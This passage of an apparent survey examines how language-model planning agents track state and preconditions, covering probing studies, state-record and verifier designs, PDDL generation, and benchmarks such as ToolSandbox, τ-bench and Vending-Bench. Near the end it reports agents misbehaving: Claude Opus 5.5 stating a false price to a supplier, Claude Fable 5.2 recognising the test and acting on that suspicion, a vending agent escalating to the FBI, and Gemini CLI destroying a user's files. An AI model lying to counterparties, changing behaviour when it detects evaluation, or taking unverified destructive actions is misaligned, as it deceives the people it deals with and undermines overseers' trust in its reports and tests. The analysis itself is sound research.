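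Individual facts were harder to read. In Blocksworld, a probe read "hand empty" perfectly but did poorly on whether one block was on another. In Logistics, a package's location was the hardest fact to read. The weak result for blocks is odd, because "unstack x from y" requires x to be on y, and the probes for applicable actions were rarely wrong. Perhaps the network computes this fact only for the blocks in the action it is processing, while the probes had to predict it for every pair of blocks. Emami and colleagues suggest that the balance of examples may also matter. "Hand empty" is true about half the time, whereas most pairs of blocks are not stacked, which makes a high F1 harder to reach.

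The models' outputs separated applicable from inapplicable actions much less well than the probes did. The table shows the results for Blocksworld, in percent. The top row is the share of test plans in which the model gave every applicable next action a higher probability than every inapplicable one:

| Measure | Random walks | Walks without repeats | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicable actions ranked first | 80 | 36 | 9 |
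| Executable plans, 3–5 blocks | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Executable plans, 6 blocks | 72 | 53 | 64 |
| Goal reached, 6 blocks | 0 | 53 | 59 |
| Executable plans, 10 blocks | 58 | 4 | 10 |
| Goal reached, 10 blocks | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The planner-trained model had learned to put almost all its probability on one good action, so it gave very little to applicable actions that don't help. Because an action's probability reflects usefulness as well as applicability, the 9% doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to tell which actions were applicable. Probes also beat the models' own answers on ACPBench Hard.

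The larger problems tested generalisation, since the models had trained on at most five blocks. Models trained on random walks still wrote many executable plans but never reached the goal. Their training walks had at most five actions, and the larger problems generally need longer plans, so these models may have learned to write plans that were too short. The other two kinds of model did better on the smaller of these problems but had almost completely failed by ten blocks.

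Probes for applicable actions still scored highly on the larger problems, even though the models' plans had become much worse. This may not be strong evidence that the models knew which actions were applicable and failed to use that knowledge, because Emami and colleagues say they analysed activations only from executable plans. If they did so here, the scores leave out the cases in which the models went wrong. The researchers also ran no causal test, so we don't know whether the encoded information guided the choice of actions.

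Writing out the state after every action made no significant difference to this knowledge, as measured by probes for applicable actions. It also made planning worse at first. In Logistics, models trained on random walks reached the goal in 5% of cases when they wrote states and 100% when they didn't. The written states made the examples much longer, and extra training data raised the average success of the state-writing models to 97%. The low scores were therefore mostly due to too little training rather than a drawback of writing states.

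### What a reasoning agent encodes before and after it thinks

These planners wrote their plans without reasoning first. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from 2025, before and after it reasoned about its next move. The agent had to walk to a goal square on a grid with walls. At every step, the prompt included a complete map showing the agent's position.

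The probes read activations from the last few formatting tokens before the reasoning and from the same kind of tokens after it. Given the coordinates of a square, they predicted whether it contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Before the reasoning, nonlinear probes got about 75% of squares right. Linear probes got only 39% right on 11 by 11 grids, where the nonlinear ones did best. The decoded map usually marked several squares around the true positions of the agent and the goal, and it missed many walls. Even on the largest grids, though, the top prediction for either position was less than two steps off on average.

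After the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell to 60%, but the agent's next action became easier to decode. A separate probe predicted it correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. For sequences of five or more actions, the probe was more accurate with activations from before the reasoning, but even then it got all of the next five actions right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. It had to predict all the actions at once, so it couldn't use its early predictions to guess the later ones.

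Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the environment to the immediate choice of action. The numbers fit that interpretation, but the probes covered only three tokens. After reasoning, the model can look back at the map in its prompt and at its own written conclusion, so it has little need to store either in those tokens. The 66.5% also suggests that the probes missed information, because the model had all but settled on its action by then and a complete readout should have come close to 100%.

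The researchers also found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid. But there are only four moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some matches will happen by chance. More importantly, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map overall, when the opposite should have been true if it had been acting on the decoded map. The agent most likely had better information about the grid than the probes could find.

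Patching also gave no clear evidence that the agent used the decoded map. In preliminary tests, swapping in activations from a different grid changed the agent's moves only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the map itself or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens, where the probes had read the map, had no effect.

The same experiment also tested preconditions more directly, through the agent's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door for it to open, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

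The agent could always see the whole map, so none of this tests its memory. Arghal and colleagues chose this setup partly because agents did badly when they could see only part of the grid, where even frontier models often retraced their steps.

### When good performance hides an incoherent map

A probe examines one state at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies between different routes to the same state. Vafa and colleagues tested for these without looking at activations. In their compression test, the network generated 30 continuations of one history, and they checked whether it also accepted each one after another history that leads to the same state. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

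The test is strict because a pair fails if any one of its 30 continuations is inconsistent. If mismatches were independent, a network would fail half its pairs with only 2.3% of its continuations inconsistent, since $0.977^{30} \approx 0.5$. The taxi network trained on random walks through Manhattan passed 50% of the time, so its low score could come from a nearly correct map and a few random errors.

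Vafa and colleagues checked this by reconstructing the map implied by the network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a route required it. The reconstructed map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then took routes from the real map and inserted random errors at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes don't explain the network's errors.

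They also tested two Othello networks from the original experiments. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the experimenters replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the first network's games were fully legal, compared with 5% of the second's. Some of the championship network's low compression score may be legitimate, because the history of a game reveals how its players tend to play even when the board is the same, but this doesn't account for its illegal moves.

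There was a hint of this difference in the probe results. The lowest error rate per square was 1.7% for the random-game network and 9.4% for the championship network. The average error on separate facts can be low even when the complete state is almost never right. A board has 64 squares, so if errors were independent, the probe would get the whole board right about a third of the time for the random-game network and about 0.2% of the time for the championship network.

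### Why a competent agent must still contain a model

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently competent agent's choices reveal an accurate model of its environment, which seems to suggest the opposite. Their theorem requires the agent to be competent at all goals up to a certain length. It also requires an environment with a finite number of states and unchanging rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes many realistic tasks, such as preparing food in a kitchen where a contaminated salad stays contaminated. Blocksworld meets this condition because the agent can always take a tower apart again.

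The argument depends mainly on the competence requirement, because a competent agent's choices between two options can be used to estimate how often an action succeeds. Suppose a gripper picks up a block successfully 80% of the time, and the agent has to commit to either at most $k$ or more than $k$ successes in 50 attempts. A perfect agent switches options at $k = 40$, which gives the success rate as 40/50, or 80%. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate has a margin of error.

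In a world without chance, such as Blocksworld, every outcome has a probability of 0 or 1, and the theorem's error bound is zero in both cases. One of the two options is certain to be achievable and the other is impossible. An agent that picks the impossible one always fails, so it isn't competent enough for the theorem to apply at any permitted failure rate $\delta$ below 1. If the environment ignores inapplicable actions, the agent's choices would also reveal preconditions. For example, the observer could learn that trying to pick up B with a full hand never works.

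The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem, because they don't meet its conditions. Their only kind of goal was to reach a destination. The network trained on shortest routes did this very well on its own routes, but it never arrived when detours replaced half of its turns. According to the theorem, an agent without an accurate map must fail at some goals, and the detours exposed such failures.

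The network trained on random walks is a harder case because it completed 97% of its routes when random detours replaced half of its turns, yet failed half of the compression tests. But it was never given goals such as trying a particular turn repeatedly and counting the outcomes, so its success with detours doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. The two methods also use different evidence. Richens and colleagues infer a model from the options an agent prefers, while the compression test covers every route that a network might produce with more than a small probability. A network can prefer the correct turn at every crossing and still sometimes produce a street that doesn't exist. An agent could also perform perfectly and fail the compression test if the way it arrived at a crossing affected its choice between two equally short routes.

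No agent is likely to meet the competence requirement for every long goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This suggests that good average performance across many long goals may be enough, at least in a tiny environment.

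The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. If an agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly but plans badly, its choices will reveal little of what it knows, and a probe may find more. The fine-tuned Blocksworld planners could be an example, since a probe could still identify the applicable actions on problems that the models mostly failed to solve. Testing this would require probing the failed plans too, and then editing the activations to see whether the models' actions change.

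## Giving agents an explicit state or an outside check

An agent that fails because it loses track of the state should do better when another component tracks the state for it, and one that fails because it overlooks preconditions should do better when a program blocks inapplicable actions. If adding one of these components improves performance, that suggests what the agent was missing.

The hint can mislead because these additions usually change several things at once. A written state record gives the model more tokens to compute with, and a checker often brings extra model calls and extra attempts at the task. Designers also add knowledge, sometimes without noticing. For example, a designer who has the record list each object as clean or dirty has told the agent that cleanliness matters, and recognizing that may have been the hard part.

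### A state line at every turn

In the simplest design, the model itself writes down the state before each action. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) adds this step to ReAct by annotating ReAct's worked examples. At every turn, the model produces a reminder of the goal, a state line, a thought and an action in a single call. In ALFWorld, the state line gives the agent's location, what it is holding and where it has been.

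With these additions, GPT-3.5 solved 77% of the 134 ALFWorld games instead of 64%, and took about 19 steps per game instead of 31. To find out which addition helped, Rozanov and Rei tried every combination on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows average success in percent. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items, modelled on Minecraft.

| Written before each action | ALFWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
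|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Act) | 51 | 27 | 19 |
| Thought (ReAct) | 58 | 23 | 26 |
| State | 51 | 22 | 31 |
| State and thought | 58 | 34 | 18 |
| Goal | 63 | 26 | 24 |
| Goal and thought | 65 | 30 | 18 |
| Goal and state | 56 | 21 | 29 |
| Goal, state and thought | 66 | 31 | 28 |

In ALFWorld, adding the state line to Act or ReAct made no difference, while adding the goal reminder raised success by 5 to 12 points. These agents seem to have lost track of the goal more often than of where they were. In TextCraft, the state line raised ReAct's success from 23% to 34% but lowered it for agents that wrote no thoughts.

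The averages also depend heavily on one small model. With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10% to 46% in ALFWorld, while the other four models together rose from about 70% to 71%. Part of the gain may not come from tracking, because the annotated examples were about 50% longer than ReAct's, and Rozanov and Rei corrected minor errors in ReAct's examples while annotating them.

This design does not correct wrong state lines. Rozanov and Rei compared GPT-3.5's lines with a record computed from the actions the game had accepted, and found that the lines were 88% accurate. The choice of fields also matters. The ReAct agent in the knife game went to six closed cabinets and drawers without opening them, so a list of places visited would have marked all six as done.

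*Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a more elaborate record of the state and splits the work between two prompts. A "reader" uses the stored state to write code for a robot arm, and a "writer" updates the state after each command. In one simulation, a clean block becomes dirty when it touches a dirty one, and the robot can't see dirt. On requests that depended on earlier events, such as collecting all the dirty blocks, Statler succeeded 65% of the time and a version without the record 5%. When only block positions mattered, the figures were 83% and 31%. Both versions were nearly perfect on requests that didn't depend on the past, so the benefit appeared where a memory of the state should help. This is better evidence about tracking than a rise in overall success. However, the designers had put cleanliness into the record, and they chose requests that language models find hard.

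Statler computes each new state from the stored one, so a mistake can carry over into later updates. The model that writes the state sometimes marked a clean block as dirty because another clean block had been placed on top of it. *LLM-State* (Chen, Xiao and Hsu, 2023) avoids carrying such mistakes forward by having GPT-4 work out the state again from the full list of past actions, but this makes the prompt grow with the task. It records the state as a list of objects with their attributes and a free-text summary of what has happened and why the latest action might have failed.

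On long household tasks in a simulator, success rose from 3 of 35 runs to 27. The success rate was about 65% without the object list, but only 14% without the summary. The simulator reported only whether an action had succeeded, so the summary's guesses about causes were valuable. When the robot once failed to put a second slice of bread into a toaster, the summary suggested that the toaster holds one slice at a time. GPT-4 apparently lacked a precondition more than a description of the current state. But the summary also helped GPT-4 fill in the object list, so removing it damaged both parts of the record.

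### A program that keeps a probability for each state

A language model can write that a door is locked, but it cannot reliably update how uncertain it is over many observations. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses an ordinary program outside the model to do this. The program keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state. The language model receives only this belief, not the history, and chooses the next action.

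The program needs two tables. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$, so it contains the effects of actions. $Z(o \mid s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ once the state is $s'$. After each action, the program first predicts the new state and then corrects the prediction with the observation:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s), \qquad b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'',a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

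The classic test problem has a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction is still 0.5, and the correction gives

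$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

Opening the right-hand door now would earn $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ points on average, so it is better to lose 1 point by listening again. If the second sound comes from the left, the belief rises to about 0.97 and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7 points on average. If it comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5.

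With the engine, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average and opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games. Without any belief, or with one that it wrote in words, it opened a door on its first turn every time and was right in 32 of 40. So the model waited for more evidence only when it saw the probabilities. The agent with the written belief never collected a second sound, so these games don't show whether a belief in words is harder to update. The engine's advantage is also less certain than these results suggest, because the agent with the engine won 21 of 25 games (84%) in a separate run, compared with 95% here.

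On a larger task, a simulated attack on a computer network with 64 possible states, the engine did not clearly improve the results. The agent with the written belief had the highest average score, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the engine improved task return in both environments. Chattopadhayay and Halder had also planned a comparison with ReAct but left it out to save money.

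These experiments tested how an agent weighs evidence about a state that does not change, so they provide little information about tracking the effects of actions. Listening does not move the tiger, and the simulated network had no working actions that changed its hidden state. The prediction step therefore had almost no changes to predict, and removing it made no clear difference.

The design guarantees that when two histories lead to the same belief, the model gets the same prompt and has the same chance of choosing each action. The compression test of Vafa and colleagues checks for something close to this. The model can still choose badly, however. In the lock task, small models moved locked files even when they were given a correct state table.

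Someone must also supply the engine with $T$ and $Z$, and if either is wrong, the engine can assign high probability to the wrong state. Size is another obstacle because an exact belief needs one probability per state, and thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states.

### Blocking actions that are not applicable

An outside checker can reject bad plans without adding the state to the prompt. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* describes a framework in which a language model proposes a plan, outside critics examine it, and their objections go into the next prompt. The framework also uses language models for other tasks, such as rewriting plans in a form the critics can read and helping people write the domain model.

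In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati calls using an outside verifier the cleanest way to improve a model's first guess, because the verifier also certifies the final plan. At least in the older experiments, models were poor at verifying their own plans. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports earlier findings that self-critique can make plans worse and that the gains came from a sound outside verifier. Similarly, in the simulator experiment, having a second call to the same model review each action hardly reduced violations.

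However, a verifier also lets the system keep guessing until a plan passes, so higher success with a verifier doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the objections. If each guess has an independent 0.3 probability of being valid, ten guesses produce at least one valid plan with probability $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$, even if the objections have no effect on the guesses.

Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, prevented precondition violations without asking the model to revise anything. They gave a language model a PDDL domain and two example problems, and it wrote a Python program for choosing actions in that domain. At every step, separate software computes the state and lists the applicable actions, from which the program should pick one. If the program picks an action that isn't on the list, the software substitutes a random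 one that is. The process returns a plan only when the state satisfies the goal, so every plan it returns is valid according to the PDDL, but it may run forever without returning one.

The programs solved 563 of 900 competition problems, against 557 for the classical planner LAMA. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains, including Blocksworld and Transport, but none of the 180 in Floortile and Sokoban. Chen and colleagues raised the total to 630 by using search in the domains where search did better on small training problems.

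The programs had perfect knowledge of the state and could not violate a precondition, so neither state-tracking errors nor precondition violations can explain the zeros. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner can meet every precondition and still make the goal unreachable. This fits Huang and colleagues' distinction between judging which actions are possible now and working out what could ever happen. Some successful plans in Transport had up to 100 times the cost of LAMA's, partly because the programs chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

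The language model only supplied a strategy before the first action, so it tracked nothing itself. Chen and colleagues selected the best program for each domain from ten attempts by each of three models, so a single attempt would probably have done worse.

### Following a procedure and keeping track of progress

A record can contain the agent's place in a procedure instead of facts about the world. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, gave agents a hierarchical task network, which breaks a task into ordered subtasks. To book a trip, for example, the agent must interpret the request, then choose an outbound flight, a return flight and a hotel. The system shows the agent its current subtask. When the agent judges the subtask complete, it requests verification, and another language-model call determines whether to move on to the next one.

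With a hand-written network, GPT-OSS-120B still solved 70% of Blocksworld tasks as they grew to nine blocks, compared with less than 5% without one. It completed both flights and the hotel in 40% of 43 travel requests with a network and in none without one. Networks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped, though less consistently.

Without a network, GPT-OSS-120B often got stuck on Blocksworld before it started planning. It read the request, then the rules, then the request again until it ran out of steps, so its poor result may not mean that it can hardly plan. Each prompt contained the current files, the result of the last step and the current task rather than a full transcript, so an agent that took no notes could lose what it had just read. Adding to the goal that the agent should have notes on both files could relieve the problem. The agent mostly lacked a record of its own progress,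 which a different workflow might have supplied automatically.

Hsiao and colleagues' networks contained no preconditions for choosing a way to break down a task, but they did supply the right order of subtasks and a description of what counts as finishing each one. Giving the agent the same network as plain text, without the system that tracks the agent's place in the network, would separate the benefit of this knowledge from the benefit of tracking.

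Planning and checking may also partly replace each other. In a small pilot, *VReAct* (2026) reports that a planning step helped stronger models only when nothing verified their work. It tentatively suggests that planning mainly gives an agent discipline, which checks provide more efficiently.

### Who supplies the preconditions

Every checker needs rules. If a person writes them, the system's success partly reflects that person's knowledge. If a language model writes them, it can leave out the same preconditions it would have overlooked in a plan.

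Suppose a model writes the Blocksworld file but omits the rule that "pick up" requires an empty hand. A classical planner can then return the faulty plan that skips "put down A", and VAL will approve that plan if it checks it against the same file. If the model instead adds a precondition that doesn't exist, the planner may fail visibly, by reporting that a solvable task has no solution.

Models make many visible errors. In *AlgoPilot* (November 2026), GLM-5 produced correct results on PDDL tasks 47–55% of the time and Qwen3-Coder less than 8%. Qwen3-Coder's score is weak evidence about its grasp of preconditions, because most of its failures came from writing Python instead of PDDL. In more than half of GLM-5's failures, the domain or problem file was missing. When either model supplied both files and still failed, the files were malformed or described an unsolvable problem, so the planner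 found no plan and never returned a valid plan for the wrong problem.

The best results come from letting a model test and repair its files. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, tested this on 106 problems from four domains, with plans of up to 557 steps. The agent received an English description of the setting, the names of the actions, the objects, the initial state and the goal. It had to work out the preconditions and effects itself. The process runs as follows:

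1. The agent writes a domain file and a problem file, and a parser rejects edits with syntax errors.
2. A classical planner looks for a plan. If there is none, it reports details such as how many actions it removed because their preconditions can never hold.
3. A second language model compares the plan with the English description, without seeing the PDDL, and suggests corrections.
4. The agent revises the files, for up to 50 rounds in total.
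5. A separate environment, whose rules the agent never sees, executes the final plan.

This produced valid plans for 95 of the 106 problems (89.6%). Laule and colleagues' adaptations of earlier PDDL-writing methods reached at most 45.3%, and models that planned directly reached 74.5%. So turning a task into PDDL is not always better than planning in plain language, and the repairs seem to matter a great deal. The agent's many rounds also gave it more computation and more chances to fix mistakes, so its lead over direct planning may not come entirely from the formal rules.

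In one of the domains, a robot sorts coloured rings on pegs. Models often planned to move a ring from underneath another ring, which the description doesn't explicitly forbid. The second language model could recognise this mistake from its general knowledge of how objects stack. The agent could then add the missing precondition, which a classical planner enforced.

Many tests of whether a model can formalise a planning problem make the job easier by supplying part of the information. The method in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) starts from descriptions of some of the facts and all of the actions, sometimes including their preconditions and effects, and can use example plans and landmarks as feedback. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) converts existing problems to match the generated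 domain file, so its test doesn't cover whether a model can also formalise the initial state and the goal.

Translating the goal can also be difficult because the domain may have no way to express it. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tests this with 90 goals that company employees wrote in plain language, half of which can't be expressed in the PDDL domain provided. A translator that substitutes the nearest expressible goal would get a certified plan for something the user never asked for.

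### Whether stronger models still need a checker

The case for outside verification rests on reliability. Checking a plan against given rules is cheap and exact, while a language model can always make a mistake. The case against relying on it is that most of the evidence for its benefits comes from weaker models. Gemini 3.1 Pro already does about as well as specialised planners with no checker and a single attempt at each task. In *VeryTrace* (2026), which checks a model's reasoning step by step, the benefit on planning tasks was clearest for the two weaker planners of the three models tested. (Checks done by ordinary code generally worked better than checks done by a language model, which supports the other side.)

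Some of this shrinking benefit is arithmetic. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$, and a verifier triggers one independent retry if the first attempt fails. The retry raises the probability of success by $p(1-p)$ and cuts the probability of failure from $1-p$ to $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.3$, success rises by 21 points, from 30% to 51%. At $p = 0.95$, it rises by less than 5 points, but failures fall from 5% to 0.25%. So a stronger model can gain fewer points from a checker even when the checker removes a larger share of its failures. Real retries help less, because a model tends to fail again on the tasks it finds hard.

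The two positions are therefore largely compatible. Strong models need less help to find a plan, but there is still reason to check the plan when a bad one would have serious consequences. However, a checker can't catch harms that its rules leave out, such as the contaminated cutting board in the simulated kitchen.

To measure how much a current reasoning model needs the checker, researchers would have to give it the same tasks and the same total number of tokens under four conditions: planning alone with longer reasoning, retrying after learning only that its plan failed, retrying after learning which precondition failed, and reviewing its own plan. If learning which precondition failed helps no more than learning only that the plan failed, the model mainly needed another attempt. If longer reasoning works just as well as the checker's feedback, the checker's only added benefit is certifying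 that the plan is valid.

The same comparison should use both human-written and model-written rules and measure success in an environment that neither set controls. It should also count good plans that the checker rejects. None of the experiments above makes this full comparison with a frontier model.

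## Agents in realistic tools and in deployment

When an agent works with a phone's settings, a customer database or a small business, it rarely gets a complete list of the preconditions for its actions. It learns many of them from error messages, which don't always appear. Current agents finish long, complicated jobs under these conditions, but agents have also destroyed files and abandoned solvent businesses, apparently after a single mistake about the state of the world. The outcome seems to depend largely on how quickly and clearly the environment reveals such a mistake.

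### A text message that the phone can't send

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, gave agents a simulated phone with 34 tools and had a second language model play its owner. In one kind of task, the owner asks the agent to send a text message while cellular service is off. In a harder version, the phone is also in low battery mode, which stops the agent from turning cellular service on:

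| Call | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off low battery mode | None | Low battery mode off |
| Turn on cellular service | Low battery mode off | Cellular service on |
| Send message | Cellular service on | Message sent |

The agent has to discover these rules by trial and error. If it starts by trying to send the message, it gets a connection error. It then tries to turn on cellular service and gets a permission error, so it turns off low battery mode. Now it has to remember to turn on cellular service and then send the message again. The two errors are weak evidence of poor tracking, because the agent didn't yet know the rules. Its behaviour afterwards is more informative. In a similar task, GPT-4 asked for the phone's location again while it was still dealing with low battery mode and had not yet turned on location service.

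ToolSandbox scores a run by how closely it matches a set of milestones, such as turning on cellular service before sending a message, so a score of 84 doesn't mean the agent completed 84% of its tasks. On the 192 scenarios with dependencies like this one, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 84.5, GPT-4o 84.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.6, while the larger Claude 3 Opus scored 74.5 and GPT-4 69.2.

Lu and colleagues attribute the two low scores to calls that the models issued at the same time. In one of their examples, a search failed because wifi was off, and GPT-4 then turned on wifi and repeated the search in a single step. It had evidently worked out that the search needed wifi, but it didn't wait for the effect. (The simulator makes every such race end badly, whereas a real phone might let some of them succeed.)

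ReAct prompting changed the overall scores of four models by less than one point. ToolSandbox suggests that error messages and the user's replies already give the model a chance to reconsider, so written thoughts add little. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't cover newer models.

### Checking only the final database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler check for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer and makes changes to a database, and it must follow a company policy. The test then compares the final database with the correct one. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out, this gives only a pass or fail and ignores the steps the agent took. An agent can pass after attempting several impossible changes and getting an error each time, or fail despite tracking the state perfectly because it misread the refund policy.

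In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent, solving fewer than 25% of retail tasks in all eight attempts. This standard is demanding, since an agent with an 84% chance of success at every attempt would reach only $0.84^8 \approx 0.25$.

The successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 technical-support tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the customer in these tasks as able to use tools too. If the agent asks the customer to change a setting, it has to find out whether the customer did so. It can't determine the state from the record of its own calls alone, much as in the task where a background job toggled the file locks.

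### A delivery that hasn't arrived

Customer-service tasks end after one conversation, but the effects of a business decision can take days to appear. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and ordered goods from suppliers by email. A sub-agent moved the goods from storage into the machine. Each part of the job is easy, so the benchmark mainly tests whether agents stay coherent over a long run.

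Results varied enormously. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average net worth of 2,218 dollars, compared with 844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went off the rails, and they usually began in the same way:

1. The agent ordered goods, and the supplier confirmed the order with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed that the goods were in storage and told the sub-agent to stock the machine.
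3. The delivery was due later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error.
4. The agent took the error for a serious fault and stopped running the business normally.

The agent had treated a predicted effect as one that had already happened, much as GPT-4o did in the cooking simulator when it assumed that meat on a stove was done. This mistake does almost no harm if the agent waits a few hours and looks again, but the agent's response to the error ruined the runs.

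In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Announcing a closure has no effect in this simulation, so the fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted it as theft. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the simulation, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It still had $476, enough for 238 days of fees.

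Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and then spent weeks demanding a refund for products it already had. Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared its business a failure, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that the delivery email already in its inbox had come after its attempt to stock the machine. It then restocked and made some sales.

### Whether the agents simply forgot

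The agents saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, although they could save notes. If losing older messages caused the failures, sales should tend to stop after this window filled up. Backlund and Petersson compared the date sales stopped with the date the window filled up across nine models and found a correlation of only 0.167. They conclude that the growing length of the input can't fully explain the failures.

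The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 on average, while its context window filled on day 111. Across the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That doesn't show that forgetting caused the failures either, because both dates are in simulated days, and an agent that does a lot each day will tend to reach both early.

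An agent that misreads the delivery date in a recent email still has that email in its context, so the typical failure can happen without forgetting. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token context window than with a 10,000-token one, though each setting had only five runs. Forgetting could still have contributed to the later decline, since for seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the window had filled.

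### How newer models run the business

The company behind the test, Andon Labs, has since made it harder. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation lasts a year, deliveries can be late, and suppliers may cheat or go out of business. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end, again starting from 500 dollars. These are average results from September 2026, with the larger sums rounded to the nearest hundred:

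| Model | Final balance in dollars |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no signs of decline. In the original test, every model slowed down and eventually stopped selling. A run now takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent that could not recover from one late delivery could hardly earn such sums. The better notes and reminders may explain part of the improvement.

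Differences in profit between the leading models are a poor guide to their state tracking, because profit also depends on finding good suppliers and negotiating hard. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th in November 2026, recognised the test and had apparently read the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale discounts. An agent that orders this cautiously could earn little even if it tracked its stock accurately.

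An agent that makes a false statement about the state may be lying rather than have lost track of it. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda, and thirteen steps later told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not got. Andon Labs says models also misremember prices "all the time", so it calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

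*AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and lists newer business simulations that add measures of progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions. To isolate state tracking, a test would also have to compare what the agent believes about its stock and orders with the simulator's records.

### Files moved into a folder that may never have existed

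Real incidents are harder to interpret. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move his coding experiments into a new folder. According to Slashdot, he couldn't find the folder afterwards, and after several failed searches the agent admitted that the files were gone. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry summarises Gupta's account of the cause, which amounts to this sequence:

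| Command | What the agent apparently assumed | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | The folder now exists | The command failed |
| Move the files into it | Each file is now in the folder | The moves overwrote all but one file |

The likely mechanism is that a move command can rename a file when the destination folder doesn't exist. The first file then takes the folder's intended name, and each later file replaces the one before it.

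Moving a file into a folder has the precondition that the folder exists. In PDDL, an action with an unmet precondition doesn't happen. On a command line, the same command can instead carry out a different operation and report no error. This failure resembles the one with the contaminated cutting board in the simulated kitchen, where nothing stopped the agent either. Listing the new folder's contents after the first move would probably have exposed the problem while most of the files were still intact.

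The evidence for this story varies in strength. Gupta could see for himself that the folder and files were missing. The AI Incident Database also links to what it calls a purported record of the whole session. Such a record can show which commands the agent issued and what they returned, but not what the agent believed when it issued them.

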